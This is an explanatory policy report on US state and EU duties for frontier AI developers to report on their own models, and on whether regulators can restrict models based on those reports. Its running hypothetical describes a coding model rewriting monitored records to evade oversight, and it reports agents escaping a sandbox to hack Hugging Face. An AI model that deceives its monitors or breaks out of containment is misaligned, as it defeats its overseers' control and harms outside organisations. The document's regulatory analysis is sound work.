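# Using mandated self-reports from AI developers as grounds for regulatory action

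## What must AI developers report about their own systems, and to whom?

A mandated self-report is a statement that a law requires an AI developer to publish, or file with an authority, about its own model. California has required such reports since January 2026, and New York and Illinois will do so from January 2027. The European Union has its own duties, which the European Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026. All of these duties fall on the few companies that train the largest general-purpose models. Under the US laws, a "frontier model" is one that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train; the European threshold is 10^25. The developer runs the tests and keeps the logs, so an official outside the company often has no other early source of information. Whether that official may restrict a model based on such a report depends largely on what the reports contain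 and who decides whether one is due.

Suppose that on Monday 1 February 2027 a safety engineer at a large developer reads through the logs of a coding model that the company uses only in-house, at offices in San Francisco, New York and Chicago. She finds that for some weeks the model has been rewriting the records that a monitoring program checks, so that the program passed actions it should have flagged. Nobody was testing the model for this. The episode has hurt no one, and as far as she can tell nothing has left the company's network. The company may owe reports to two states by Thursday and to a third by 16 February, or it may owe none, depending on how it reads one clause of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, which New York and Illinois copied.

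For a mandated self-report, the legislature sets the subject in advance for every developer, but each developer must recognize, without being asked, when it has something to report. This differs from answering a subpoena or an information request, where an official chooses the question. It also differs from a voluntary statement, such as a blog post about a failed test, where the company chooses the subject and timing and could have said nothing.

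A single document can contain more than one of these. Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing its tests, capabilities, risks and safeguards, and the card often covers far more than any statute requires. SB 53 lets a developer make its required disclosures in the system card. When a developer does this, some paragraphs are mandated self-reports and the rest are voluntary, but the card doesn't mark which are which. Anyone who wants to rely on a sentence from the card first has to check it against the statute's list of required disclosures.

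### California

SB 53 divides developers into two tiers. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large frontier developers have considerably more obligations.

Most of the duties refer to "catastrophic risk", defined narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition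 excludes risks from information that anyone could find elsewhere in similar form.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover ten topics, including the capability thresholds the developer chooses for recognising a dangerous model, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model) and the risks of using its models in-house. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

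A frontier developer must post a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller developer needs to give only basic information, namely a web address, a means of contact, the release date, languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and whatever else it did to follow its framework. A California Assembly committee noted in its analysis that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures", so two companies can both comply after testing for different things at very different depths. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material if they describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the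 full version for five years.

None of this applies to the engineer's model, because "deploy" in SB 53 means making a model available to a third party. For in-house use, a large developer must instead send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a confidential summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it gives the office in writing. The word "any" means that the summary covers only the assessments the company has made, and how thorough those are depends on its own framework. Still, if the company decides that the episode with the logs is not an incident, this summary is where it is most likely to be reported.

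The incident report is the duty with a short deadline. The California Legislature gave "critical safety incident" four parts:

1. unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
3. loss of control of a frontier model, if someone dies or is hurt as a result;
4. deception of the developer by a frontier model, in order to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

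Only the fourth can apply before someone comes to harm. The engineer's finding clearly meets most of it, because the model interfered with monitoring outside any test designed to provoke that. Whether the finding meets the last condition is unclear, because SB 53 does not define it. The company's lawyers could reasonably argue that a coding model which hides its shortcuts has not changed the odds of fifty deaths. Her colleagues on the safety team could reasonably answer that their whole risk assessment assumed a working monitor, and that this model can interfere with one. The developer decides first whether the finding meets the condition, and nobody outside the company knows that it is making that decision.

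If the company does classify an event as an incident, it has 15 days from "discovering" it to tell Cal OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the company has 24 hours to report it to an appropriate authority, such as a police force or public safety agency. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a portal that accepts the internal-use summaries, as well as incident reports from developers and the public. The incident form has four elements: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. A developer that learns more afterwards "may" amend the report but does not have to, so the state is sure to get only the initial account, written when the company knew least about the incident.

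These reports are exempt from California's public-records law. Cal OES or the Attorney General can pass incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From January 2027, Cal OES must also produce a yearly summary with the names removed.

The definition of a critical safety incident excludes the theft of a model's weights if no one is injured. It also seems to exclude the best-known failures of 2026. That summer, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped a controlled test and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three outside organisations. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, regarded this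 as a mistake. The public therefore learned of that hack from a statement that California's incident-reporting rule did not require.

According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI itself has since asked for SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The proposal addresses a second gap in the law. SB 53 requires a developer to report what it discovers, but the developer's only duty to look comes from the commitments in its own framework.

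The law also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers are also barred from misleading anyone about their compliance with their frameworks. Statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. As worded, the ban covers blog posts and press interviews as well as filings, so a company can break the law with a statement it was not required to make.

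### New York and Illinois

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the amendment brought the Act much closer to California's law. Both now have the same four-part definition of a critical safety incident, framework, transparency report, ban on false statements and 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

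New York's ordinary deadline differs from California's. Under the New York Act, a developer has 72 hours to report to a new office within the Department of Financial Services. That period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. The second trigger matters more, because it means a company cannot easily delay the deadline by delaying its conclusion. California's "discovering" leaves room to argue that discovery comes only at the end of an internal review. In the engineer's case, New York could say that the 72 hours began on Monday, when she read the logs.

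New York's rules also differ from California's in smaller ways. A developer needs the New York office's agreement to send its internal-use summaries on a schedule other than quarterly. The office may make rules that add reporting duties, including duties to supply information after an incident. Those duties could close the gap that California left by making amendments optional. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement, which covers ownership and contact details but not how a model behaves.

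Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Illinois keeps New York's 72-hour deadline but drops the first of New York's two starting points, leaving only the reasonable-belief test. Developers send the report to the state's Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security.

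Illinois's frontier AI safety law requires incident reports from 1 January 2027. The Act postpones only the safety framework and the audits to January 2028, and its section on incidents has no start date of its own, so the general start date applies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, instead lists incident reports among the duties that begin in January 2028.

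Illinois adds audits to the template. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to check its compliance. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets access to the unredacted versions of what the developer has published and writes a report on whether the developer substantially complied, where it deviated and how good its internal controls are. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the Attorney General.

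An outsider writes the audit report, so it is not a self-report, but it could be used to check several self-reports. The Illinois General Assembly required an audit of compliance with "this Section", which covers frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and false statements. Incident reports are covered in the next section. An auditor would look at the company's procedures for identifying incidents, since the framework must describe them, but the Act does not expressly require anyone to check whether the company reported every incident.

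### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Under Article 52, in the text adopted in 2024, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that threshold or of learning that it will, so a notification can fall due before training has finished. The provider may argue in the notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no such risk. The Commission publishes a list of the models classified as carrying systemic risk.

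Article 55 requires providers of these models to track, document and report serious incidents, along with possible corrective measures, to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The fixed deadlines come from the Code of Practice, which providers can sign as a way of showing that they comply with the Act. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the evaluation organisation METR, lists the deadlines by type of harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The five-day category includes the theft of model weights even if no one is injured, so it covers thefts that the American definition excludes.

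The engineer's case runs the other way. Deception of the developer, with no breach and no harm, is not among the four types.

Follow-up reporting is much more demanding in Europe. A signatory must send an intermediate report at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolution, with a root-cause analysis and the chain of events. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's safety chapter. Meta has not, and must show compliance by other adequate means. Kodama and Chen quote Commission guidelines which warn that companies outside the Code may receive more requests for information. Such a company may therefore end up giving officials, in answer to their questions, some of the information that a signatory would volunteer under the Code's fixed headings.

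Signatories must also give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time they place a model on the European market. The report describes the model, the assessment of its systemic risks, the safeguards, and the company's justification for concluding that the remaining risk is acceptable. If the company later has reasonable grounds to think that this justification has been materially undermined, it must update the report. The company would probably have to do so because of the engineer's finding if her coding model is closely related to one on sale in Europe and the Model Report for that one relied on the same monitoring program.

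| Report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Publicity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety framework (California; New York from 2027; Illinois from 2028) | Being a large frontier developer | Standing duty; changes within 30 days | The public | Public, with redactions |
| Transparency report (all three states) | Release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Before or at release | The public | Public, with redactions |
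| Internal-use summary (all three states) | An assessment of catastrophic risk from in-house use | Every three months, or another schedule | Cal OES; the New York office; the Illinois agency | Confidential |
| Incident report, California | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Cal OES; for the 24-hour report, an appropriate authority | Confidential; anonymised yearly summary |
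| Incident report, New York | Determination, or facts supporting a reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Office in the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour report, an appropriate authority | Confidential; anonymised yearly summary |
| Incident report, Illinois | Facts supporting a reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Emergency agency and Attorney General; for the 24-hour report, an appropriate authority | Confidential; anonymised yearly summary |
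| Audit report, Illinois (from 2028) | Yearly independent audit | 30 days after the developer receives it | The public, the agency and the Attorney General | Summary and redacted copy public |
| Article 52 notification, EU | Model meets, or will meet, the 10^25 threshold | Two weeks | European Commission | Commission lists the models |
| Serious-incident report, EU | Serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office | Not published |
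| Model Report, Code of Practice | Placing a model on the EU market | By the time of placing | AI Office | Summary only, where needed |

### Capabilities and events

The reports in the table make two kinds of claim. "The model entered another company's servers on 11 July" describes an event. It has a date and a victim, it can be checked against logs, and the victim can often confirm it. "The model can break into well-defended servers" describes a capability, meaning what the model would do under certain conditions. That claim depends on which tests the developer ran, how hard the testers tried to elicit the ability, what tools the model had and whether its safeguards were switched on. When a model fails such a test, it may lack the ability or the testers may have failed to elicit it, so a developer's honest report about a capability can still be wrong.

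Whether a capability is "dangerous" also depends on a threshold, which the developer sets in its own framework under the state laws. No threshold is needed to determine whether an event happened, though the event may be weaker evidence of future behavior than it seems. For example, one break-in under unusual test conditions does not establish that the model would do the same in ordinary use.

No US state requires a developer to report a model's dangerous ability when the developer discovers it. If a company discovers in January that a model can help design a pathogen, and releases the model in June, the transparency report is due in June. The state might learn of the ability sooner through an internal-use summary, but only if the company has assessed the risk of using the model in-house. The California Legislature said incident reporting was meant to let the government respond "in the event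 that advanced capabilities emerge", but a capability alone satisfies none of the four parts of the incident definition. The European notification arrives early, but the operations count shows only how much computation went into a model. The developer reports the model's capabilities later, in the Model Report.

The engineer's case is difficult because the fourth part of the American definition combines the two kinds of claim. By Monday evening, the logs show that the model altered the records and the monitor missed it. Whether this "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" depends on what the model could do next, and her colleagues may need weeks of testing to form a view. Until then, the company's lawyers can argue that the facts do not yet support a reasonable belief, and that the reporting period has not begun in any of the three states.

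## Who can restrict a model, and can a report set that power in motion?

If the company reports the engineer's finding as a critical safety incident, no state official who receives the report can order it to switch the coding model off. In California, New York and Illinois, the Attorney General can seek a fine for breaches of the reporting laws, but a company can obey those laws while running a dangerous model. The European Commission can have a model restricted on the market or withdrawn from it, but this power largely doesn't cover a model that never leaves the company. The US federal government has no statute for restricting models, though it can sometimes get a similar result with export controls. A bill in the House would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model immediately. None of these laws or bills requires anyone to restrict a model because its developer has reported something.

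### Fines under the state laws

In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes SB 53 as the compromise that followed, a law about transparency rather than control. The penalties in SB 53 fit that description. A large frontier developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or file a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or fails to follow its own safety framework. The Legislature left enforcement to the Attorney General. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, but the penalty section doesn't mention them.

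Releasing a dangerous model is not on the list, so a report of a dangerous capability is useful to the Attorney General mainly as evidence that the company broke its framework. A California Assembly committee noted that a large developer must comply with its framework, which makes the company's promises in it legally binding.

Suppose a company promises in its framework to release a model only to vetted customers once the model reaches the company's "high" threshold for cyberattacks. In April, its testers find that a new model has reached the threshold. In June, the company releases the model to everyone and publishes the April result in its transparency report. To win a penalty, the Attorney General has to show that the company made the promise, that the model reached the threshold and that the company didn't limit access. The promise is in the public framework, the test result is in the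 transparency report, and an investigator can check access by opening an account. The Attorney General doesn't have to prove that the model is dangerous, because the company's duty arose from its own conclusion that the model had reached the threshold.

Many promises are harder to check from outside. If the developer had promised in its framework to keep the model's weights on an isolated network, the transparency report would still prove that the threshold had been reached, but the Attorney General would probably need a subpoena to find out whether the weights were kept there.

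This route is weak mainly because the developer writes the promises. A promise of "appropriate safeguards" is much harder to breach than one of "vetted customers only". A developer can also change its framework without anyone's approval, so a company that saw the April result coming could have raised the threshold in March. The $1 million fine is also small, at 0.2% of a year's revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that counts as large. Paying it doesn't oblige the company to withdraw the model.

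New York and Illinois allow penalties of up to $3 million for subsequent violations, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank. The think tank adds that the state laws do not clearly limit the penalty for a continuing violation to a fixed sum per day, so a determined Attorney General might be able to multiply the penalties.

New York nearly had a stronger rule. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Under the ban, a company's report that its safeguards often failed to stop users from getting help with a pathogen would have been evidence that the release was illegal. The March 2026 amendment removed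 the ban. Such a report now helps the Attorney General only if it shows that the company breached another duty, such as a promise in its framework that the safeguards would work better.

### Suits for injunctions

State attorneys general also have older powers. California's Unfair Competition Law lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop an unlawful business practice, and a practice can be unlawful because it violates another statute. New York's Executive Law allows a similar suit against repeated or persistent illegality. In the cyberattack example, a judge could order the company to keep its promise to confine the model to vetted customers, which would effectively restrict the model on terms the company wrote itself.

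SB 53 mentions only a penalty, and whether California could also get such an order for a breach is unsettled. If it could, a company whose own report proves most of the violation would start at a disadvantage. The California Supreme Court held in *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983) that when a public body will probably win a case under a law that provides for injunctions, courts presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. To rebut that presumption, the defendant has to show that the order would do it grave or irreparable harm.

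An Attorney General can also sue over harm that a model has already done, without relying on a reporting law. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* mentions that Rob Bonta, California's Attorney General, sued OpenAI in November 2026 over cyberattacks by its agents. In either kind of case, a judge hears both sides and then decides whether to restrict the model.

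### The European route

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had powers over general-purpose models under Articles 90 to 93 of the AI Act, and can back them with fines under Article 101. Incident reports and Model Reports go to the Commission's AI Office, so the body that reads them can also begin the process of restricting a model.

The Commission would usually begin by asking the provider questions. Under Article 91, it can require the documentation the provider has to keep and any further information needed to assess compliance. A two-page incident report can thus lead to a request for the logs and test results behind it. The provider has some right not to admit an infringement, but it faces a fine if it supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

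Under Article 92, the AI Office can then test the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access through an interface or to the source code. It may do this to check compliance when the documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk. Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts can prompt such an investigation by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert" that a model poses a concrete risk at European level. The panel has to give reasons and describe the facts. A published system card could provide some of those facts, so even a passage the developer included voluntarily could help start an investigation.

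Under Article 93, the Commission may "request" that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although this is called a request, a provider that ignores it can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million.

The wording leaves it unclear which measures a report alone could justify. Before the Commission asks for measures to reduce a systemic risk, an Article 92 evaluation must have raised "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on restriction and recall requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the text would let the Commission have a model withdrawn on the basis of the provider's report, yet require it to carry out its own evaluation before asking for a better filter.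 A court would probably be reluctant to accept that, because the European principle of proportionality requires stronger grounds for a harsher measure. The Commission would therefore be wise to test the model first unless the provider's report was very clear.

A report may not lead to a restriction. The Commission has no duty to follow up a report, the Act sets no deadline for it to do so, and it can accept a provider's commitments and make them binding instead of restricting the model. In the engineer's case, if the company had to update the Model Report for a model on sale in Europe because of her finding, the Commission could investigate and restrict that model. A recall would not cover the coding model, because the company never put it on the market.

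### Export-control letters

The US federal government's closest existing equivalent to a halt order comes from export law. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which goods, software and technology need a licence to leave the country. Its regulations also let it notify a single company that it now needs a licence for a named item, destination or customer because of the risk of military or weapons use. Such an "is informed" letter takes effect without public consultation or a prior hearing. Congress exempted these decisions from the ordinary judicial review of agency action, so a company challenging one in court is mainly limited to constitutional claims and the argument that the bureau exceeded its powers.

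A letter of this kind controls exports, so it cannot directly forbid an American company to serve Americans. But under export law, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export. A developer that received a letter about a model's weights could need a licence before it copied them to a data centre abroad, or before some of its foreign engineers worked on them. It is less clear whether letting a foreign customer query the model over the internet counts as an export, since the weights don't move. If the letter did cover such access and the company couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, it might have to withdraw the model from everyone.

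A mandated self-report could lead to such a letter, since California can pass incident reports to the federal government and the bureau can consider information from any source. But the bureau needs a link to foreign military or weapons use, and the engineer's finding about altered records doesn't provide one. A finding that a model can help design a nerve agent would be much more relevant, but the state laws don't require developers to report it promptly. Commerce nevertheless took action against certain Anthropic models in June 2026, before Congress had passed any reporting law.

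### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would replace these improvised methods with an express power to stop a model. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists its referral to two House committees that day and no later action as of September. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte said in September he hoped for a hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December.

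Developers would report critical safety incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours. The definition is wider than in the state laws because it includes stolen weights and loss of control even if nobody is hurt. But for deception by a model, it keeps the condition that the conduct "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", so the engineer's company could dispute those words at the federal level too. The Under Secretary must review every report, but the bill does not specify what must happen after the review.

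Section 8 lets the Secretary of Commerce restrict a model if the Secretary finds that developing, deploying or internally using it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines that as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material *risk* of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in damage. On a literal reading, a material chance of disaster must exist now, but the disaster itself need not be close. A developer's report that a model can give expert help with a biological weapon might be enough to show such a chance. A developer would reply that this reading makes the word "imminent" meaningless, and that the Secretary needs evidence that someone is about to use the model in that way. If the courts agreed with the developer, reports of capabilities would rarely be enough, and reports of events would matter far more.

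The procedure starts with a provisional order, for which the Secretary needs a "preliminary determination" but no technical assessment. The developer normally gets notice, a hearing and a chance to fix the problem first. The Secretary can skip these steps if the danger is too imminent, but must explain why in writing. The order takes effect when the developer receives it. If the developer received it on 1 March, the timetable could run as follows.

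| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 1 March | The provisional order takes effect |
| 11 March | Last day for the developer to apply for an expedited hearing |
| 10 April | Last day for the Secretary to hold the hearing and decide, if the developer applied on 11 March |
| 14 April | The Secretary issues a final order, one day before the provisional order would lapse |
| 13 July | The final order lapses unless the Secretary has renewed it |

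A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. If the developer applies for a hearing, the order can end sooner, seven days after the Secretary's decision. The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional order is in force, and can't issue another provisional order for much the same conduct unless the facts are materially different. The Secretary therefore usually has at most 45 days to turn an initial suspicion into a reasoned case.

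At the hearing, the Secretary must show the developer all the information behind the order and has the burden of proving that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill doesn't define that phrase. If the main evidence is the developer's own report, the company will learn little from the record. It would have to argue that its report was mistaken or out of date, or that the Secretary had misread it. The Secretary may choose the hearing officer, so the decision stays within the department that issued the order.

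A final order requires a written finding that states its factual basis and the main reasons for it. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, a technical assessment using those methods must accompany the finding. The order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time. A report from February could help to justify an order in April, but to renew it in July the Secretary would need to show that the danger remained. The Secretary must lift the order, in whole or in part, once the developer has met the order's conditions or the danger has passed.

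No court could review a provisional order until a final one had replaced it, unless the developer claimed that the statute or the Secretary's authority under it was unconstitutional. After a final order was issued, the developer could sue in the federal district court in Washington, which could set the order aside if it was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. The order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it.

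The Secretary could restrict a model's use only in part, for instance by limiting it to certain customers or requiring a particular safeguard. Unlike the European Commission, the Secretary could also stop the in-house use of the engineer's coding model. The order would by default cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million, with each day counted separately, and a wilful violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

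Section 8 neither requires the Secretary to act on a developer's report nor forbids it. Only independent verification organisations, private bodies that would assess developers under a federal licence, would have a duty to bring a case to the Secretary. If one determines that a model's safeguards fall short in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours. The Secretary must then consider an order but need not issue one. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire such an organisation, so nobody would have a duty to refer a smaller company's case.

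A developer's report could still lead to a referral indirectly. After a critical safety incident, the Under Secretary may order a new assessment of one of these very large companies, and the assessor could examine its systems and unredacted records. If the assessor confirmed the company's report and judged the danger imminent, the 72-hour duty would apply. The Secretary would then have an outside assessor's finding as well as the company's own account.

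Another part of the bill would allow restrictions without an emergency. As in California, large developers would have to comply with their own frameworks, but the US Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction "ensuring compliance" as well as a fine of up to $1 million per violation per day. In the earlier example, the Attorney General could then use the transparency report to help obtain a court order limiting the cyber-capable model to vetted customers, without having to prove a catastrophic risk. SB 53 does not expressly provide for such an order.

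The bill would also make Section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could no longer use an export-control letter for that purpose, though it could presumably still send one on ordinary export grounds.

### A federal duty to report capabilities

Representative Nathaniel Moran has drafted a separate bill that deals only with reporting. According to Collab365 Spaces' *US lawmaker proposes mandatory reporting for serious AI safety failures*, developers would have seven days to notify Commerce of dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents, and Commerce would alert Congress to the most serious cases within 48 hours. The duty to report capabilities is significant because the state laws set no such deadline for them. But the draft doesn't detail penalties for failing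 to report. The summary also mentions no power to act on what Commerce learns, so any order would have to come from another law, such as the FRONTIER Act.

### California's November recommendations

California may create its own power to restrict models. In September 2026, after the summer's hacking incidents, Governor Newsom told state agencies to propose changes to the law, including a "kill switch" and a wider duty to report loss of control. The resulting announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 18 November 2026), recommends that the state set baseline safety standards itself, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and have the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

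UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays an Anadolu Agency report, describes the shutdown power in more detail. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that humans would lose control of the model. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could immediately ask a court for a temporary injunction. The FRONTIER Act would mostly rule out such injunctions during the provisional stage. According to CalMatters, the state would use the power when a company refused to contain a system itself.

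This proposal makes loss of control a separate ground for action, which could matter in a case like the engineer's. Her company's report would show that a model had defeated the program meant to monitor it. Officials could rely on that without first predicting fifty deaths, although they would still need compelling evidence of a serious risk. They would also learn of it sooner, because the recommendations would cut the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 48 hours. Licensed verifiers would give the state their unredacted findings, which officials could compare with the company's account.

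None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and CalMatters quotes Governor-elect Xavier Becerra as promising to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The Act's list of barred subjects does not include shutdown orders. If both plans passed as they stand, California might keep the power to stop a model but lose its own reporting system, and its Attorney General would have to opt in to receive the reports that developers file with the federal government.

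## Have developers' own statements been used against them so far?

Governments have used developers' statements against them, but mostly ones the developers chose to publish. No government has publicly restricted a model because of a mandated self-report. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of two models, reportedly because of a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). In November California asked a court to make OpenAI change how it tests its models, basing much of its case on OpenAI's own publications and on an admission to the state's investigators.

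Some mandated reports may have had effects that outsiders can't see. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are confidential in California, so a filing could have led an official to ask questions without the public knowing. A restriction on a released model would be much harder to keep secret, because customers notice when a model becomes unavailable.

### The order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

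On 12 June 2026, Anthropic announced that it was disabling access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two of its most advanced models. The US government had ordered it to suspend access for everyone who was not a US national. While the order was still in force, Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reported that the government had not published the order, the reasons for it or its legal basis.

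Anthropic called the order an "export controls directive". News reports said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued it, so its most likely legal basis is the power to send "is informed" letters under the Export Control Reform Act. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. As Just Security pointed out, this order was unprecedentedly broad because it covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States. Anthropic turned both models off for everyone.

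The public information about the government's evidence comes from Anthropic. The company said officials were worried about reported methods for jailbreaking the models, and it replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and common to other AI models. Even if that is true, officials could reasonably treat a common flaw as urgent in an unusually capable model, because the same jailbreak does more harm on a model that can write a working cyberattack than on one that can't. To justify the order on that basis, they would need evidence of what these two models could do without their safeguards, and Commerce has not made any public.

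Commerce probably did not learn of the jailbreak from a mandated self-report. Of the three state laws, only SB 53 was in force in June, and a jailbreak alone does not meet its definition of a critical safety incident. A system card is a more plausible source for the other half of the case, what the model can do with its safeguards off, because developers often describe this in their cards. Commerce may have relied on Anthropic's card, but the order is unpublished, so outsiders cannot check.

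The secrecy also makes it hard to judge why the government acted. In February the Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Just Security reported speculation that the government was targeting the company. Commerce could have addressed that speculation by publicly explaining what the threat was, what steps would remove it, and whether other companies' models faced the same treatment.

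Commerce withdrew the order on 30 June, after 18 days, with reporting commitments attached. The restriction therefore came before the promise to report. Reports made under that promise are hard to classify as mandated or voluntary, because no statute requires them, but a company that has just had two models shut off isn't volunteering them freely either. If Commerce reinstated the order because of one of these reports, it would come close to restricting a model on a mandated self-report, but the duty to report would come from a bargain with the department rather than a statute.

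### The attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that its systems had been attacked. Five days later, OpenAI said its own AI agents were responsible. Agents are programs that use a model to carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. OpenAI had been testing the models in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The agents got out, then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to enter Hugging Face's servers, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

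OpenAI gave a longer account in August in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), writing that the attack took place on 11–13 July and that it discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. It has also called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. OpenAI also admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

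SB 53's incident rule did not require OpenAI to publish its account. Pho reported that California considered the attack below the law's reporting threshold. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and the only part of the definition that can apply before anyone is harmed, deception of the developer, also requires materially increased catastrophic risk.

In August, when OpenAI asked for SB 53 to go further, Fortune (2026) reported that the company had lobbied against the law in 2025. One expert told the magazine that the request might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. This is a reason for some caution about OpenAI's motives, but the gap in the law exists regardless of them.

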